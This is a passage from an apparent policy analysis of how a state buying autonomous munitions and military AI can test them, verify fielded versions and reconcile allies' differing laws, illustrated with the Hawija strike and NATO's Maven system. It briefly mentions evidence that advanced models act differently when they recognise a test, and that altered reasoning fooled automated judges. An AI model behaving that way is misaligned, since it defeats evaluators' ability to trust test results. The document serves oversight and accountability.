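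Finally, a crew may not know which profile the munition carries. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 lacked one set of identification codes because nobody had loaded them. A crew with files called "Border 3" and "Border 3 new" could make a similar mistake. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues express missions in a command language for autonomous vehicles but keep the plans understandable to people, which they consider necessary for ethical responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* would go further and turn the mission plan into a legal instrument that software evaluates at the time of each act. Khachatryan's article for the Lieber Institute suggests shared tools that read the autonomy settings in each nation's fleet.

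B can start with an easier check. Before each launch, the crew reads the four lines back from the munition itself, because the planning computer shows only what someone intended to load.

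## Testing a system whose code the buyer may not see

A crew that reads the four lines back from the munition knows its settings, but not whether it will operate according to them. State B can find that out only by testing, and state A's export controls and the supplier's trade secrets may prevent B's testers from seeing most of the software.

The Pentagon has a milder version of this problem with its own suppliers. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) says that many test methods from AI research don't suit Pentagon programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, responds by requiring programme managers to let testers see the training data and the model's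 technical specifications. Test organisations also advise on contract terms that cover the trained model and the developer's computing environment. A foreign buyer will seldom get all of that, so B needs to know how much it can learn with less access.

### Four levels of access

Suppose B's testers can only watch what the munition does. They show it a tanker truck taking oil to market, and it flies on. That is the correct result, because B's profile forbids attacks on fuel trucks. But the testers cannot tell whether the profile blocked the attack or the model scored the tanker 0.93, just under B's attack threshold of 0.95. If the low score was the reason, the block may not work at all, and better light could be enough to cause an attack. The tests can only establish how often the munition did the right thing in cases like those B tried.

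Access to settings and logs would resolve the tanker case. A log entry that reads "fuel truck, 0.97, blocked by national profile" shows that the rule worked. Scores also make each trial more informative, because they show that a cattle lorry scoring 0.94 only just passed. The log doesn't show why the model gave that score. B also has to trust the supplier's software to record events correctly, though B can partly check the log against its own video.

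Training-data records include the labelling guide and the sources of the images. They could show that the training images included none of the cattle lorries common on B's border, or that the company labelled every vehicle in a military convoy as military. They would also help B's testers avoid testing the model on images it was trained on. However, these records describe what the company tried to teach the model, and a model can learn something else from the same images.

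If B gets the model and source code, its engineers can read the part of the program that applies the settings. They would find a switch that deletes "fuel truck" and rescales the other scores, a fault that behavioural tests might miss for months. They could also run millions of altered images on their own computers. But they couldn't read a definition of "military truck" in the model's weights. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that even developers cannot interpret the internal workings of the most advanced models, so they evaluate them mainly by observing responses to chosen inputs. The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also accepts that an individual decision may be impossible to explain and relies on testing instead. B would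 therefore still have to test the system's behaviour, though full access would make those tests cheaper and better targeted.

Suppliers that refuse full access may offer a compromise. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes dividing the evidence for a system's safety into modules, so that a supplier could hide the contents of its own. B would then see the supplier's claims about the model but not the evidence for them. An independent laboratory that both sides trust would serve B better, if A licensed it to see the code. B should give the laboratory precise questions, such as whether switching off a category blocks attacks or only deletes the label, because a certificate that the software is "safe" would not answer them.

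techUK's opinion piece *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that control of military AI depends less on where the data is stored than on being able to evaluate a system under real operating conditions. This is only partly right, because B can learn from testing when to stop relying on the munition, but also needs a way to fix or replace it.

### An audit of the munition

B's testers write at least one pair of test cases for each item on the list of legal differences and each condition of the Article 36 review. The two cases in a pair differ in one legally relevant feature. B's lawyers write down the correct result for each case before anyone runs the test, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome result later.

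| The munition should attack | One change | Correct result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Military truck on the emptied front line | The truck is in the town | Ask for human approval |
| Tank, with the radio link working | The enemy jams the link | Abort |
| Army lorry with a cargo body | The lorry has a fuel tank instead | No attack |
| Army lorry without markings | The lorry has red cross markings | No attack |
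| Military truck just inside the search area | The truck is just outside it | No attack |

If the munition attacks in both cases, the rule isn't working. If it holds fire in both, B has learned nothing about the rule and needs a clearer first case. If B changed several features at once, it couldn't tell which one mattered.

The testers should also change features that ought to make no difference, much as Abboud and colleagues swapped the countries in their prompts. For example, they could paint a cattle lorry green. If a munition attacks the lorry only after this change, it is relying on colour.

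These pairs show whether a rule works, but not how often the munition will fail in use, because B chose hard cases. To measure the failure rate, B needs ordinary cases in the proportions found in its own area. Its staff could film the border and the vehicles local people drive there at different hours and in different seasons, including on market days and during the harvest. The Ministry of Defence also requires tests at the edges of the approved operating conditions, and evidence that the system behaves safely outside them.

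B should not let the supplier see its test images. The Department of Defense requires an independent test set that shares no item with the developer's data and that developers never see. If B sends the supplier images that the system got wrong so that the supplier can fix the fault, B must replace those images in its test set, because the next version may have trained on them. The same care applies to data from allies. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. British testers could use such data too, but only the part that nobody has used for training.

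The tests must cover the configured system, with B's profile loaded on the munition's own processor and a crew at the controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The law firm Burges Salmon draws a similar lesson from the British ministry's guidance for suppliers, which calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model. To test approvals in towns, B could mix wrong requests with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones an operator catches with 12 seconds for each request. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation. If operators approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

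Finally, B has to count missed targets, because a munition that never attacked would pass every test for wrongful attacks. B expected the munition to miss 30% of military vehicles at a threshold of 0.95. If the tests show that it misses 60%, commanders will be tempted to lower the threshold in battle. B should report wrongful attacks, missed targets and needless requests for approval separately, since a single accuracy figure could improve while one of them got worse.

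### How many trials B needs

Suppose the munition wrongly attacks a civilian lorry with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no wrongful attack in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. Showing a failure rate under 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing one under 0.1% takes 2,995.

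B needs separate trials for each kind of object it wants to protect. With eight categories, such as ambulances, school buses and aid lorries, B needs 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials to show a rate under 1% for each. If B spread 299 trials over all eight, each category would get about 37, and its upper limit would be about 8%.

Even with 2,392 trials, if the munition really failed 1% of the time in all eight categories, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one category passed by luck. To be 95% confident about all eight together, B needs 505 trials in each, or 4,040 in total.

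Good systems can also fail by bad luck. B assumed that its detector flags 0.4% of civilian vehicles at the 0.95 threshold, which is well under 1%. Such a detector has only about a 30% chance of getting through 299 civilian vehicles without a wrong flag, so B would reject it about 70% of the time. B can avoid this by running more trials and allowing some failures:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate under 1% |
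|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

With 1,049 trials and five failures allowed, the same detector would pass about three times in four. B has to choose the plan beforehand, because testers who keep adding trials until the result looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Some rules can be tested without hundreds of trials. A block on attacks outside the search area is ordinary code, so B can test points on both sides of the boundary and, with enough access, read the code. Learned recognition needs the larger number of trials because its results can vary from one lorry to the next.

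### Why similar and simulated trials count for less

The formula assumes that each trial gives fresh information. Suppose B's 299 images come from 13 videos, each showing one lorry in 23 frames. If the model recognises the lorry in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images in each group and r, from 0 to 1, measures how closely results within a group agree. With m = 23 and r = 0.5, the divisor is 12, so the 299 images give only as much information as about 25 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 12%.

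Simulation can produce thousands of scenes in an afternoon, but the same program draws them all. If it leaves out the mud that confuses the real camera, every scene will lack it. The Ministry of Defence warns that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person does, so a scene that looks realistic to B's officers may still give misleading results. B should film some real scenes, recreate them in the simulator and compare the model's scores on both. Simulation is most useful for finding failures and for trying things too dangerous to stage. B should base its failure rates on real trials.

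The language model at B's headquarters is also hard to test because it can give different answers to the same question. Richard and colleagues suggest running each task repeatedly with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, to learn how much the results normally vary. Repeating one scenario doesn't show how the model handles others, however. B also can't leave all the marking to another language model. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which altering a system's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the automated judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

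### Checking that the fielded version is the tested one

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. B can compute hashes for everything it tested, including the model's weights, the program, the category list, the map and B's own profile. It can then compare them with the hashes of the same files on the munitions in its stores.

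A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The supplier's signature proves only that the file came from the supplier, and an update B has never tested would carry it too. B's ministry should therefore sign the tested software as well as the profile, and the munition should not launch without both signatures.

If the munition computes its own hashes, B is relying on the software it wants to check. B's staff can instead pick munitions at random from the crates and copy their memory with B's own equipment. If 59 munitions from a large stock all match, B can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the stock differ.

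Reading the source code helps only if the installed program was built from it, so a similar check applies here. B's engineers should compile the code themselves and see whether the result has the same hash as the delivered program. This works only if the supplier has set up the build to produce an identical file each time.

Hashes of the program and model are not enough to verify a system that keeps a memory. An AI agent, which pursues a goal using tools and stored information, may behave differently next week even if nobody updates it. B can save the agent's memory when testing it and restore that memory before each operation, but the agent then loses whatever it has stored since the test. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, B cannot compute its hash and has to rely on the supplier's word and on repeated tests.

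For every launch, the munition's logs should record the hashes, the profile, the scores and any rule that blocked an attack. B should store the logs where the supplier cannot alter them. After a bad strike, investigators could then rerun the exact version that was used.

### When an update can keep old results

B should test an update even if the supplier calls it minor because it added only a few hundred training images. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, often in ways that are hard to trace. JSP 936 requires tests of old as well as new behaviour after such an update, partly to detect "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another.

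An update can inherit an old result only if B can show that nothing the result depended on has changed.

| Change | What B can keep | What B must test again |
|---|---|---|
| New map of towns | Recognition results | Area limits and approval in towns |
| Threshold raised from 0.95 to 0.97 | Stored scores, from which B can recalculate errors | A few flights with the new value |
| Security fix to the radio software | Recognition results, if the model's hash is the same | Lost contact and human approval |
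| New processor | Recognition results, if old and new scores match on the same images | Timing, and a sample of complete flights |
| Retrained model or new camera | Tests of area and time limits, if that code is the same | All recognition tests |

B needs more than behavioural access to use this table. A buyer that can only watch the munition cannot tell which parts have changed, so it has to repeat the whole audit after every update.

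### What Britain, the United States and NATO require

The United Kingdom's JSP 936 requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI that the Ministry of Defence develops or commissions. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's teams may have to build extra testing capacity. Pollard (2025), a minister, repeated the same-confidence requirement in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, and said the ministry would also use independent assurance firms.

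Under the British directive JSP 936, the Responsible AI Senior Officer in each part of the ministry must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. The directive is less demanding when Britain is the seller. The officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the customer's use would follow British policy, and "should" marks a recommendation in this directive. The paragraph on exports does not mention the customer's law, so a state that bought from Britain would still have to assess the legal questions itself.

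Practice lags behind the policy. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) called implementation "formative" and reported a pressing need for consistent contract terms and qualified staff. The senior officers do not test or certify systems themselves, so a buying team without its own experts may have nobody who can question the supplier's evidence. Powell and Oswald (2024) had already warned that outsourcing reduces direct oversight of development and that the resulting AI may not meet legal and ethical requirements.

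Britain has also begun to compare products by running them. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced in November 2025 a platform that could assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It builds on a Royal Navy project in which the ministry tested several suppliers' models side by side. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes a competition for drone vision software that judges actual performance as well as written proposals. Test results are a better basis for buying than marketing material, and fuller testing is due to follow before deployment.

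American rules give testers more access, but under the manual, testers assess a system for American missions and against the Pentagon's five ethical principles and, where it applies, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and another guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) does the same for autonomous systems.

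The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test methods mature. In June 2026 the Pentagon nonetheless launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and concluded that these practices do not support broad claims about how such systems will behave in the field.

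There are gaps for other kinds of AI too. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core test guidance for military software lacks some of the AI-specific content programmes need, so programmes have to add it from supplementary guidance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog that surveyed projects including target recognition. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. B should therefore ask A for the test report on its exact version, rather than treat the rules as proof that somebody ran the tests.

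NATO has principles for AI and says its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is the focal point for governing responsible use of AI in the alliance. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions check AI projects against international law and NATO's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline, but JSP 936 described the standard as still in development in November 2024. Once the standard is finished, a certificate could still cover only what the members agree on.

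### Rare failures, enemies and ageing results

Some failures are too rare to measure. If B's munitions pass 100,000 civilian vehicles during a war, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 100 wrongful attacks. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The British Military Aviation Authority (2025) acknowledges that AI can bring hard-to-quantify safety risks, and that it cannot prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", meaning safeguards elsewhere in the design. For the munition, these would include the limits on area and flight time, which work even when the model is wrong.

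The 3/n rule also assumes that B's trials resemble what the munition will meet, but an enemy will look for the cases the munition handles worst. The American manual requires testers to try methods such as deceiving the model or poisoning its data. B can give a team a month to try to fool the munition with disguised lorries. B will have found a weakness if the team succeeds, but a failed attempt gives B only some reassurance and no percentage for how often the munition will err.

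Test results can also go out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because its surroundings or the enemy have changed. Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence have expiry conditions and a named person responsible for it. B's results might lapse after six months, at the first snow or when the enemy adopts a new disguise. There is also evidence that advanced models may act differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may overstate how well they will behave in use.

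These limits affect what B can reasonably claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising all the evidence about a system around explicit claims. B's tests could support the claim that "on the emptied front line, in daylight, this version with this profile wrongly attacks fewer than 1% of civilian lorries", but never the broader claim that "the munition complies with IHL". A commander can use the narrower claim and can see that it doesn't cover the town at night.

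### Sharing tests with allies

Few buyers can afford thousands of trials for every version. If five allies divided the 2,392 trials, each would run about 480, and a supplier that refused to host five separate teams might accept one joint team. The allies could also film more kinds of terrain and vehicles than any one of them could alone.

But pooled results can hide local failures. If the munition wrongly attacked 5% of the ambulances on B's border and none in the other four countries, the five-country average would be 1%. The allies should share results by region, and B would still need enough trials of its own to measure the rate on its border.

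The allies' laws also differ on which results are correct. Suppose the allies show the munition 300 tankers taking oil to market, and the model labels nearly all of them "fuel truck". An ally that accepts the American view of war-sustaining objects would count an attack as correct, while B would count it as a serious failure. They can still share the trial if they record every category and score and each state marks the results against its own law. B could then apply its profile to the stored scores. This works for single images but not for whole flights, because one blocked attack changes where the munition goes and what its sensors detect next.

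Sharing works best for questions on which the allies agree, such as whether the munition recognises an ambulance or what it does when the enemy jams the link. But each additional country that holds the test images makes it more likely that the supplier or an enemy will obtain them. B should keep secret a few hundred cases from its own border, marked by its own lawyers.

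## Using systems from several nations in one operation

State B can test its munition and lock its own rules into it, but in most wars B will fight beside allies. An American drone may find the lorry, a Danish officer may pass on the report, and B's munition may attack it. Each state is responsible for its own part under its own law. Allies have dealt with such legal differences for decades, and most of their methods rely at some point on a person who has time to refuse.

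### Caveats, division of tasks and Article 21

Commanders learn of national caveats before an operation and plan around them. In Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in Kabul and the north. Planners apply a caveat about a place days before the attack, and B's munition can store it as a search area, so no pause is needed during the attack. A caveat about a kind of target does require a pause, unless the system can reliably recognise that kind of target.

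Commanders can also divide tasks, giving each job to a state whose law allows it. American aircraft might attack oil trucks while B's artillery attacks enemy guns. This needs no pause either, as long as the tasks aren't reassigned. If software gives each target to the closest weapon, it can assign an oil truck to B's artillery, and someone in B then has to notice that B's law forbids the attack.

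The Convention on Cluster Munitions has written rules for one difference between allies. Article 21 lets a member take part in operations with non-members that may use cluster munitions. The member must tell its partners about its obligations and do its best to discourage them from using these weapons. It may not use them itself, or expressly request them when it alone controls the choice of munition. An officer from B can therefore ask an American battery for artillery support and leave the choice of shell to the Americans.

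Software that recommends a weapon for each target can make it harder to tell whether an officer has requested cluster munitions. If it proposes American cluster shells and B's officer clicks "accept", that may count as a request. Here too, complying with Article 21 depends on a pause that gives the officer time to see which weapon the program chose and change it. B could reduce the problem by removing cluster munitions from the options its officers can select.

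A country can use its red card to refuse a mission only if there is a pause before the mission in which to decide. Dutch experience over Iraq shows that this pause is of little use when the person holding the card can't see the evidence behind the mission.

### The red card over Iraq

From October 2014 the Netherlands flew F-16s in Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State. According to an official inquiry (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025), the Dutch detachment commander in Jordan was formally the Red Card Holder and could delegate the task. The holder checked each proposed strike against international humanitarian law and the Dutch rules of engagement, could ask for changes such as a different time of attack, and had to consult The Hague when in doubt.

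The arrangement started badly because Dutch officers could not enter the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar until 16 December 2014, when the Netherlands and Qatar signed an agreement on the officers' legal status. For the first weeks, American staff in Jordan delivered the mission details on paper. After that, one delegated officer did the job in Qatar, working about 16 hours a day without days off, until two officers took over in May 2015. The officers could accept strikes that were estimated to cause no civilian casualties. If the estimate was any higher, they had to refuse the strike or call the commander.

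The inquiry found no record of a Dutch officer using the red card during an attack. The Netherlands refused missions earlier in the process, while the coalition was still asking which country would take a target. After consulting The Hague, it declined to bomb a chlorine gas plant because of the risk to civilians. It turned down another mission in May 2015 after extra video showed civilians near the target.

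The length of the pause depended on the mission. For a planned strike, the officer checked the target before the coalition assigned it, and could only watch once the jets were on their way. For air support to ground troops, nobody knew the target in advance. The officer judged each request over the radio, sometimes with drone video, and the pilot judged it again from a few kilometres away. On 17 October 2014, a Dutch pilot diverted a falling bomb onto waste ground because two unidentified vehicles had appeared on the screen.

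### Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed a workshop in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State built armoured car bombs. The estimate before the strike was that no civilians would die. A large store of explosives on the site blew up and destroyed buildings far beyond the target, and at least 70 civilians died.

The inquiry's January 2025 report concluded that the intelligence services had missed the explosives, according to a later addendum (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). The report also found that Dutch and American forces should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, including families who had fled there. The American commander had knowingly accepted a risk because of the damage car bombs were doing. The Dutch had acted carefully in one respect by moving the attack from nine in the evening to midnight.

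They could do little more with what they had, because their officers in Qatar had no lawyer or intelligence specialist with them. The detachment's legal adviser was in Jordan because of restrictions imposed by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partners partly lifted those restrictions in February 2015, but the adviser did not reach Qatar until late June, after the strike. Denmark, also outside the Five Eyes, had sent a lawyer and an intelligence officer from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer found the information too weak.

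The addendum quotes Dutch correspondence that shows the problem more clearly. In October 2014 a Dutch officer in Qatar reported having to take the collateral damage calculation on trust, without being allowed to see it. That month the military intelligence service warned the chief of defence that staff in the coalition's headquarters had no insight into the underlying data. The Netherlands was therefore checking proportionality with a number without knowing what it was based on.

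American agencies knew somewhat more. According to USCENTCOM's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the CIA, citing four human sources, agreed that the site probably belonged to Islamic State but noted the potential for collateral damage. Such a comment protects civilians only if the officer who can refuse the mission reads it and knows how much weight to give it.

The Dutch government still considers the strike lawful, as the defence minister wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026). That may be right, given what the Dutch could have known at the time, but Denmark's example suggests they could feasibly have checked more. A Dutch investigation of a strike in Mosul, *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026), found the same dependence on partners' intelligence. The building was a lawful target on the information available then, but civilians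 lived there, and planners had wrongly treated two adjoining buildings as one.

Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* reports that the minister accepted all the inquiry's recommendations. The ministry also plans to seek letters of intent from its usual partners to settle matters such as the reporting of civilian casualties before a coalition forms. But the minister acknowledged that states outside the Five Eyes will probably keep relying on others for intelligence. B is likely to rely on others too, and some of the intelligence it receives will now come from software.

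### When the information comes from a model

NATO's main system of this kind is its version of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. NATO bought it on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The customer was Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. DefenseScoop reported that NATO's stated purposes for the system include "intelligence fusion and targeting", planning and faster decisions, and that its tools include large language models.

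The Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026). Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that it is cleared for classified networks and for real missions as well as exercises. A NATO admiral told Janes in March that the alliance was installing it in all its operational headquarters. A representative of the alliance's military headquarters told Janes that nine member states were already using Maven in 2025.

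Maven is decision-support software, so B's officer can still use a red card to refuse a proposed target. The Dutch officers could also refuse targets, but their position had weaknesses that a model may make worse.

Allies can share a score more easily than the evidence behind it. If some of the images or intercepts are restricted to Americans, B's officer may receive only "weapons workshop, 0.94", much as the Dutch received a damage estimate without the calculation. If a human analyst had written the file, the analyst could at least answer the officer's questions by phone.

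Agreement between allies is also weaker evidence that a target is valid when they share a system. Suppose analysts in two countries each wrongly confirm one civilian building in ten as a target. If they work independently, both will confirm the same civilian building about once in a hundred cases. If both accept the output of one model with the same error rate, they will both be wrong in one case in ten, and adding more countries that accept its output will not lower that rate.

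More targets also leave less time to review each one. An officer working a 16-hour day can spend at most 48 minutes on each of 20 proposals. If software raises the number to 200, the limit falls to less than five minutes, before subtracting time for meals or calls to the capital.

Hawija also shows that identifying a target correctly is not enough to judge the danger to people nearby. Islamic State was building car bombs there, so a model that scored the site 0.99 for "car-bomb workshop" would have been right. People died because the file did not include how much explosive was in the sheds or that people lived around them. A high score does not show whether anyone has checked for either.

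B should therefore ask for each entry to show, along with the score, the legal category, the age of the data, which country supplied it, what B is not allowed to see, and what nobody has checked. B also needs an intelligence officer in the headquarters who can question the entry, as Denmark had. If B can keep up only by approving targets without those facts, it should take fewer targets.

### AUKUS trials and the nationality of a machine

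With Maven, allies share information and people decide what to do with it. The AUKUS partners, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, went further in an April 2023 trial in Wiltshire, where their drones worked as one swarm to detect and track military vehicles. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were flying.

The three navies have shown that they can control one another's autonomous craft at sea, according to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026). In February 2026, more than 200 of their staff tested about thirty systems off Australia's east coast and carried out a live strike with a one-way attack munition. These trials did not establish whose rules should govern an attack.

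Suppose a British officer controls an American drone that runs an Australian recognition model. If the model mislabels a fishing boat as a military supply vessel, the three countries may disagree about who has to check the label and who may call off the attack. Existing standards do little to settle such disagreements. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* points out that NATO's standard for drone control lets one country's ground station assign tasks to another's aircraft, but doesn't specify whose legal limits apply when the aircraft carries them out.

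In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, the US Air Force asks researchers what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system, and how that affects its use and a state's responsibility for it. The question is about "mosaic" operations, in which commanders keep recombining sensors, decision-makers and weapons from several countries. The page summarises a 2025 thesis by Lars Okmark, who found that the law of the sea assumes a ship has a crew and a master, and leaves unclear the nationality of a ship without them.

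Agreeing on each system's nationality would help a coast guard decide whose vessel it has stopped. It would help much less with an attack, because a drone registered in the United States could strike on a British order. Allies would do better to record four facts about every attack: who owned the platform, who controlled it, whose model classified the target and whose information the model used.

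### Two designs for shared permission

The Geopolitical Monitor article proposes a Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol, which uses software to limit how much a coalition's AI systems may do alone. Before an operation, each state writes a machine-readable profile of the levels of autonomy it allows. One level might allow only the interception of incoming missiles, the next might allow attacks under supervision, and the highest might let the system start an attack within agreed rules. The software matches each state's levels with the others' and computes a floor, the most conservative level that every participant accepts, and the coalition authorises nothing above it. The software recalculates the floor whenever a state joins, leaves or amends its profile.

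States would also sign orders with cryptographic keys held in their own hardware. Intercepting a missile might require one state's signature, attacking an agreed category of target might require signatures from a majority, and attacking anything else might require signatures from all of them. The states can negotiate these thresholds. In the article's example of a patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, any two of the four can authorise an attack on an agreed category of target, which is less than a majority.

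Each state would keep its own secret log. Whenever a target or an order passed from one state to another, the sender would publish a hash of the relevant entries. An agreed body could then confirm, without reading the entries, that they existed at the time and that nobody had altered them since. This could have helped the inquiry into the Hawija strike. The Dutch ministry told the inquiry that video from the morning after the strike had been overwritten, then found it at an air base in 2025. A published hash would have proved that the recording had existed, but nobody could have learned from the hash where the recording was or whether it showed everything that mattered.

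Finally, if a drone cannot reach a partner whose confirmation it needs, the protocol requires it to fall back to the most conservative level its standing orders allow. The drone needs new authorisation to return to the earlier level, even after the link recovers.

The "Autonomy Under Law" design, published in November 2026 in *Law at the Speed of AI*, is based on agreements between national systems instead of one common level. Each state registers its system at home. An agreement between two systems records both states' caveats, and a component in each system checks proposed actions against the same version of that agreement. For chosen classes of attack, the system may use force only if separate components, each under a designated officer, all allow it.

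For every other class, the design compares the two systems' records after the action. If one state loaded an old version of a caveat, the partners will learn of the mismatch only after the missile strike. B should therefore insist on joint approval in advance wherever a mistake could kill someone.

The designs also treat a jammed drone differently. Under the protocol, losing contact with a partner immediately narrows what the drone may do. In the November design, the drone carries its rules and continues until it reaches the limits of area, time and target that officers set before launch. B might prefer the November design for open sea, where the situation changes slowly, and the protocol near a port.

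Both remain proposals. The protocol's only demonstrations are two written scenarios, and nobody has publicly reported a trial. Supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm AI agents cause with and without the November design, but the team hasn't published results. The design's worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and lethal autonomous weapons are left to a later paper. The design also doesn't settle whose server decides when two countries' systems run on separate ones, a question that could stall a real negotiation.

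### Why the strictest level is not enough

The protocol's floor depends on being able to rank the states from permissive to strict. This is impossible for two hypothetical allies, States X and Y. State X requires a person to approve every attack, but it allows attacks on war-sustaining targets, such as a tanker carrying oil that the enemy sells. State Y lets its systems attack at sea without supervision, but never attacks war-sustaining targets.

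| Attack at sea | X | Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship, with human approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy warship, without human approval | No | Yes | No |
| Oil tanker, with human approval | Yes | No | No |
| Oil tanker, without human approval | No | No | No |

On autonomy, X is stricter. A floor at X's level would let the coalition attack the tanker after an officer approved it, which Y forbids. On targets, Y is stricter, but Y's rules would let a drone attack a warship with nobody supervising, which X forbids. Neither state's rules can serve for both. The coalition may make only the attacks that appear in both lists, so the shared set is the intersection of the two:

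S = P(X) ∩ P(Y),

where P(X) is the set of attacks that X permits. Here it contains one row of the four.

Taking the lowest level gives the same answer only if each level allows everything the level below it allows. The article partly addresses this by describing caveats as the intersection of what members are willing to do, and by letting a coalition set different limits for different capabilities. But its sample levels measure only how far a system may act alone. For X and Y, the profiles would also need entries for the kind of target and the place.

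Limiting the software to actions that both nations' rules allow works only if the nations define their terms the same way. If X's model labels the tanker a "naval supply ship", the software will look up the wrong row and allow the attack. X and Y must also agree on whose officers can give human approval, since X may not accept approval from a lieutenant in Y's navy who has never read X's rules.

Unlike permissions, which are limited to what every nation allows, duties add together. If X requires a warning to merchant crews and Y requires a video record of every strike, a joint attack has to include both. Following only the duties X and Y share would leave out the warning and the recording.

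The shared set can also become very small. Suppose there are ten categories of target and each of four allies excludes two. The allies share eight categories if they all exclude the same two, but only two if no two allies exclude the same category, even though each ally allows eight.

### Two signatures out of four

Suppose X and Y run a naval operation with two more states, V and W, and any two of the four can authorise an attack by signing an order. V agrees with X that tankers are lawful targets, and those two sign an order to sink one. The order is valid, but the attack may use Y's radar or even Y's drone. Y then takes part in an attack that its own law forbids, even though Y did not sign the order.

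Four states can form six pairs, three of which leave out Y. If only Y objects, any of those three pairs can overrule it. If W objects too, the other two states can still overrule them both.

If an attack is outside the shared set of actions that all four states permit, a two-signature rule lets some states give permission that only others can give. Inside the set, this danger disappears. All four states have already permitted attacks on warships with human approval, so the two signatories only have to confirm the facts, for example that the ship is hostile and that no ferry is close to it. Two people may be enough for that if they use separate information. The software should check the shared set first and ask for signatures only if the attack is in it.

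Requiring only two signatures out of four is also risky because, if jamming splits the patrol into two pairs, each pair has enough signatures to act. The pairs may then send different weapons at the same ship or issue contradictory orders. In general, two separated groups can both reach a threshold of k signatures out of n if 2k is no greater than n. If three of the four signatures were required, at most one group could reach the threshold.

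The protocol would limit the damage by reducing the coalition's authority when it loses contact with a member. That works only if the software can tell a member that has lost contact from one that has left. Suppose Y's departure would put tankers back in the shared set. If the software treated lost contact as departure, an enemy could loosen the coalition's rules by jamming Y's communications. Y's limits should therefore stay in force until its government formally withdraws.

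### Speed, visible differences and vetoes

Critics of joint approval will first object that it takes too long. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, so a ship under attack can't wait for three foreign officers to approve its defence. The protocol sensibly makes an exception for missile defence, which needs only one signature. For other attacks, the proposal is meant to keep the coalition working at machine speed, which requires hardware that signs without waiting for a person.

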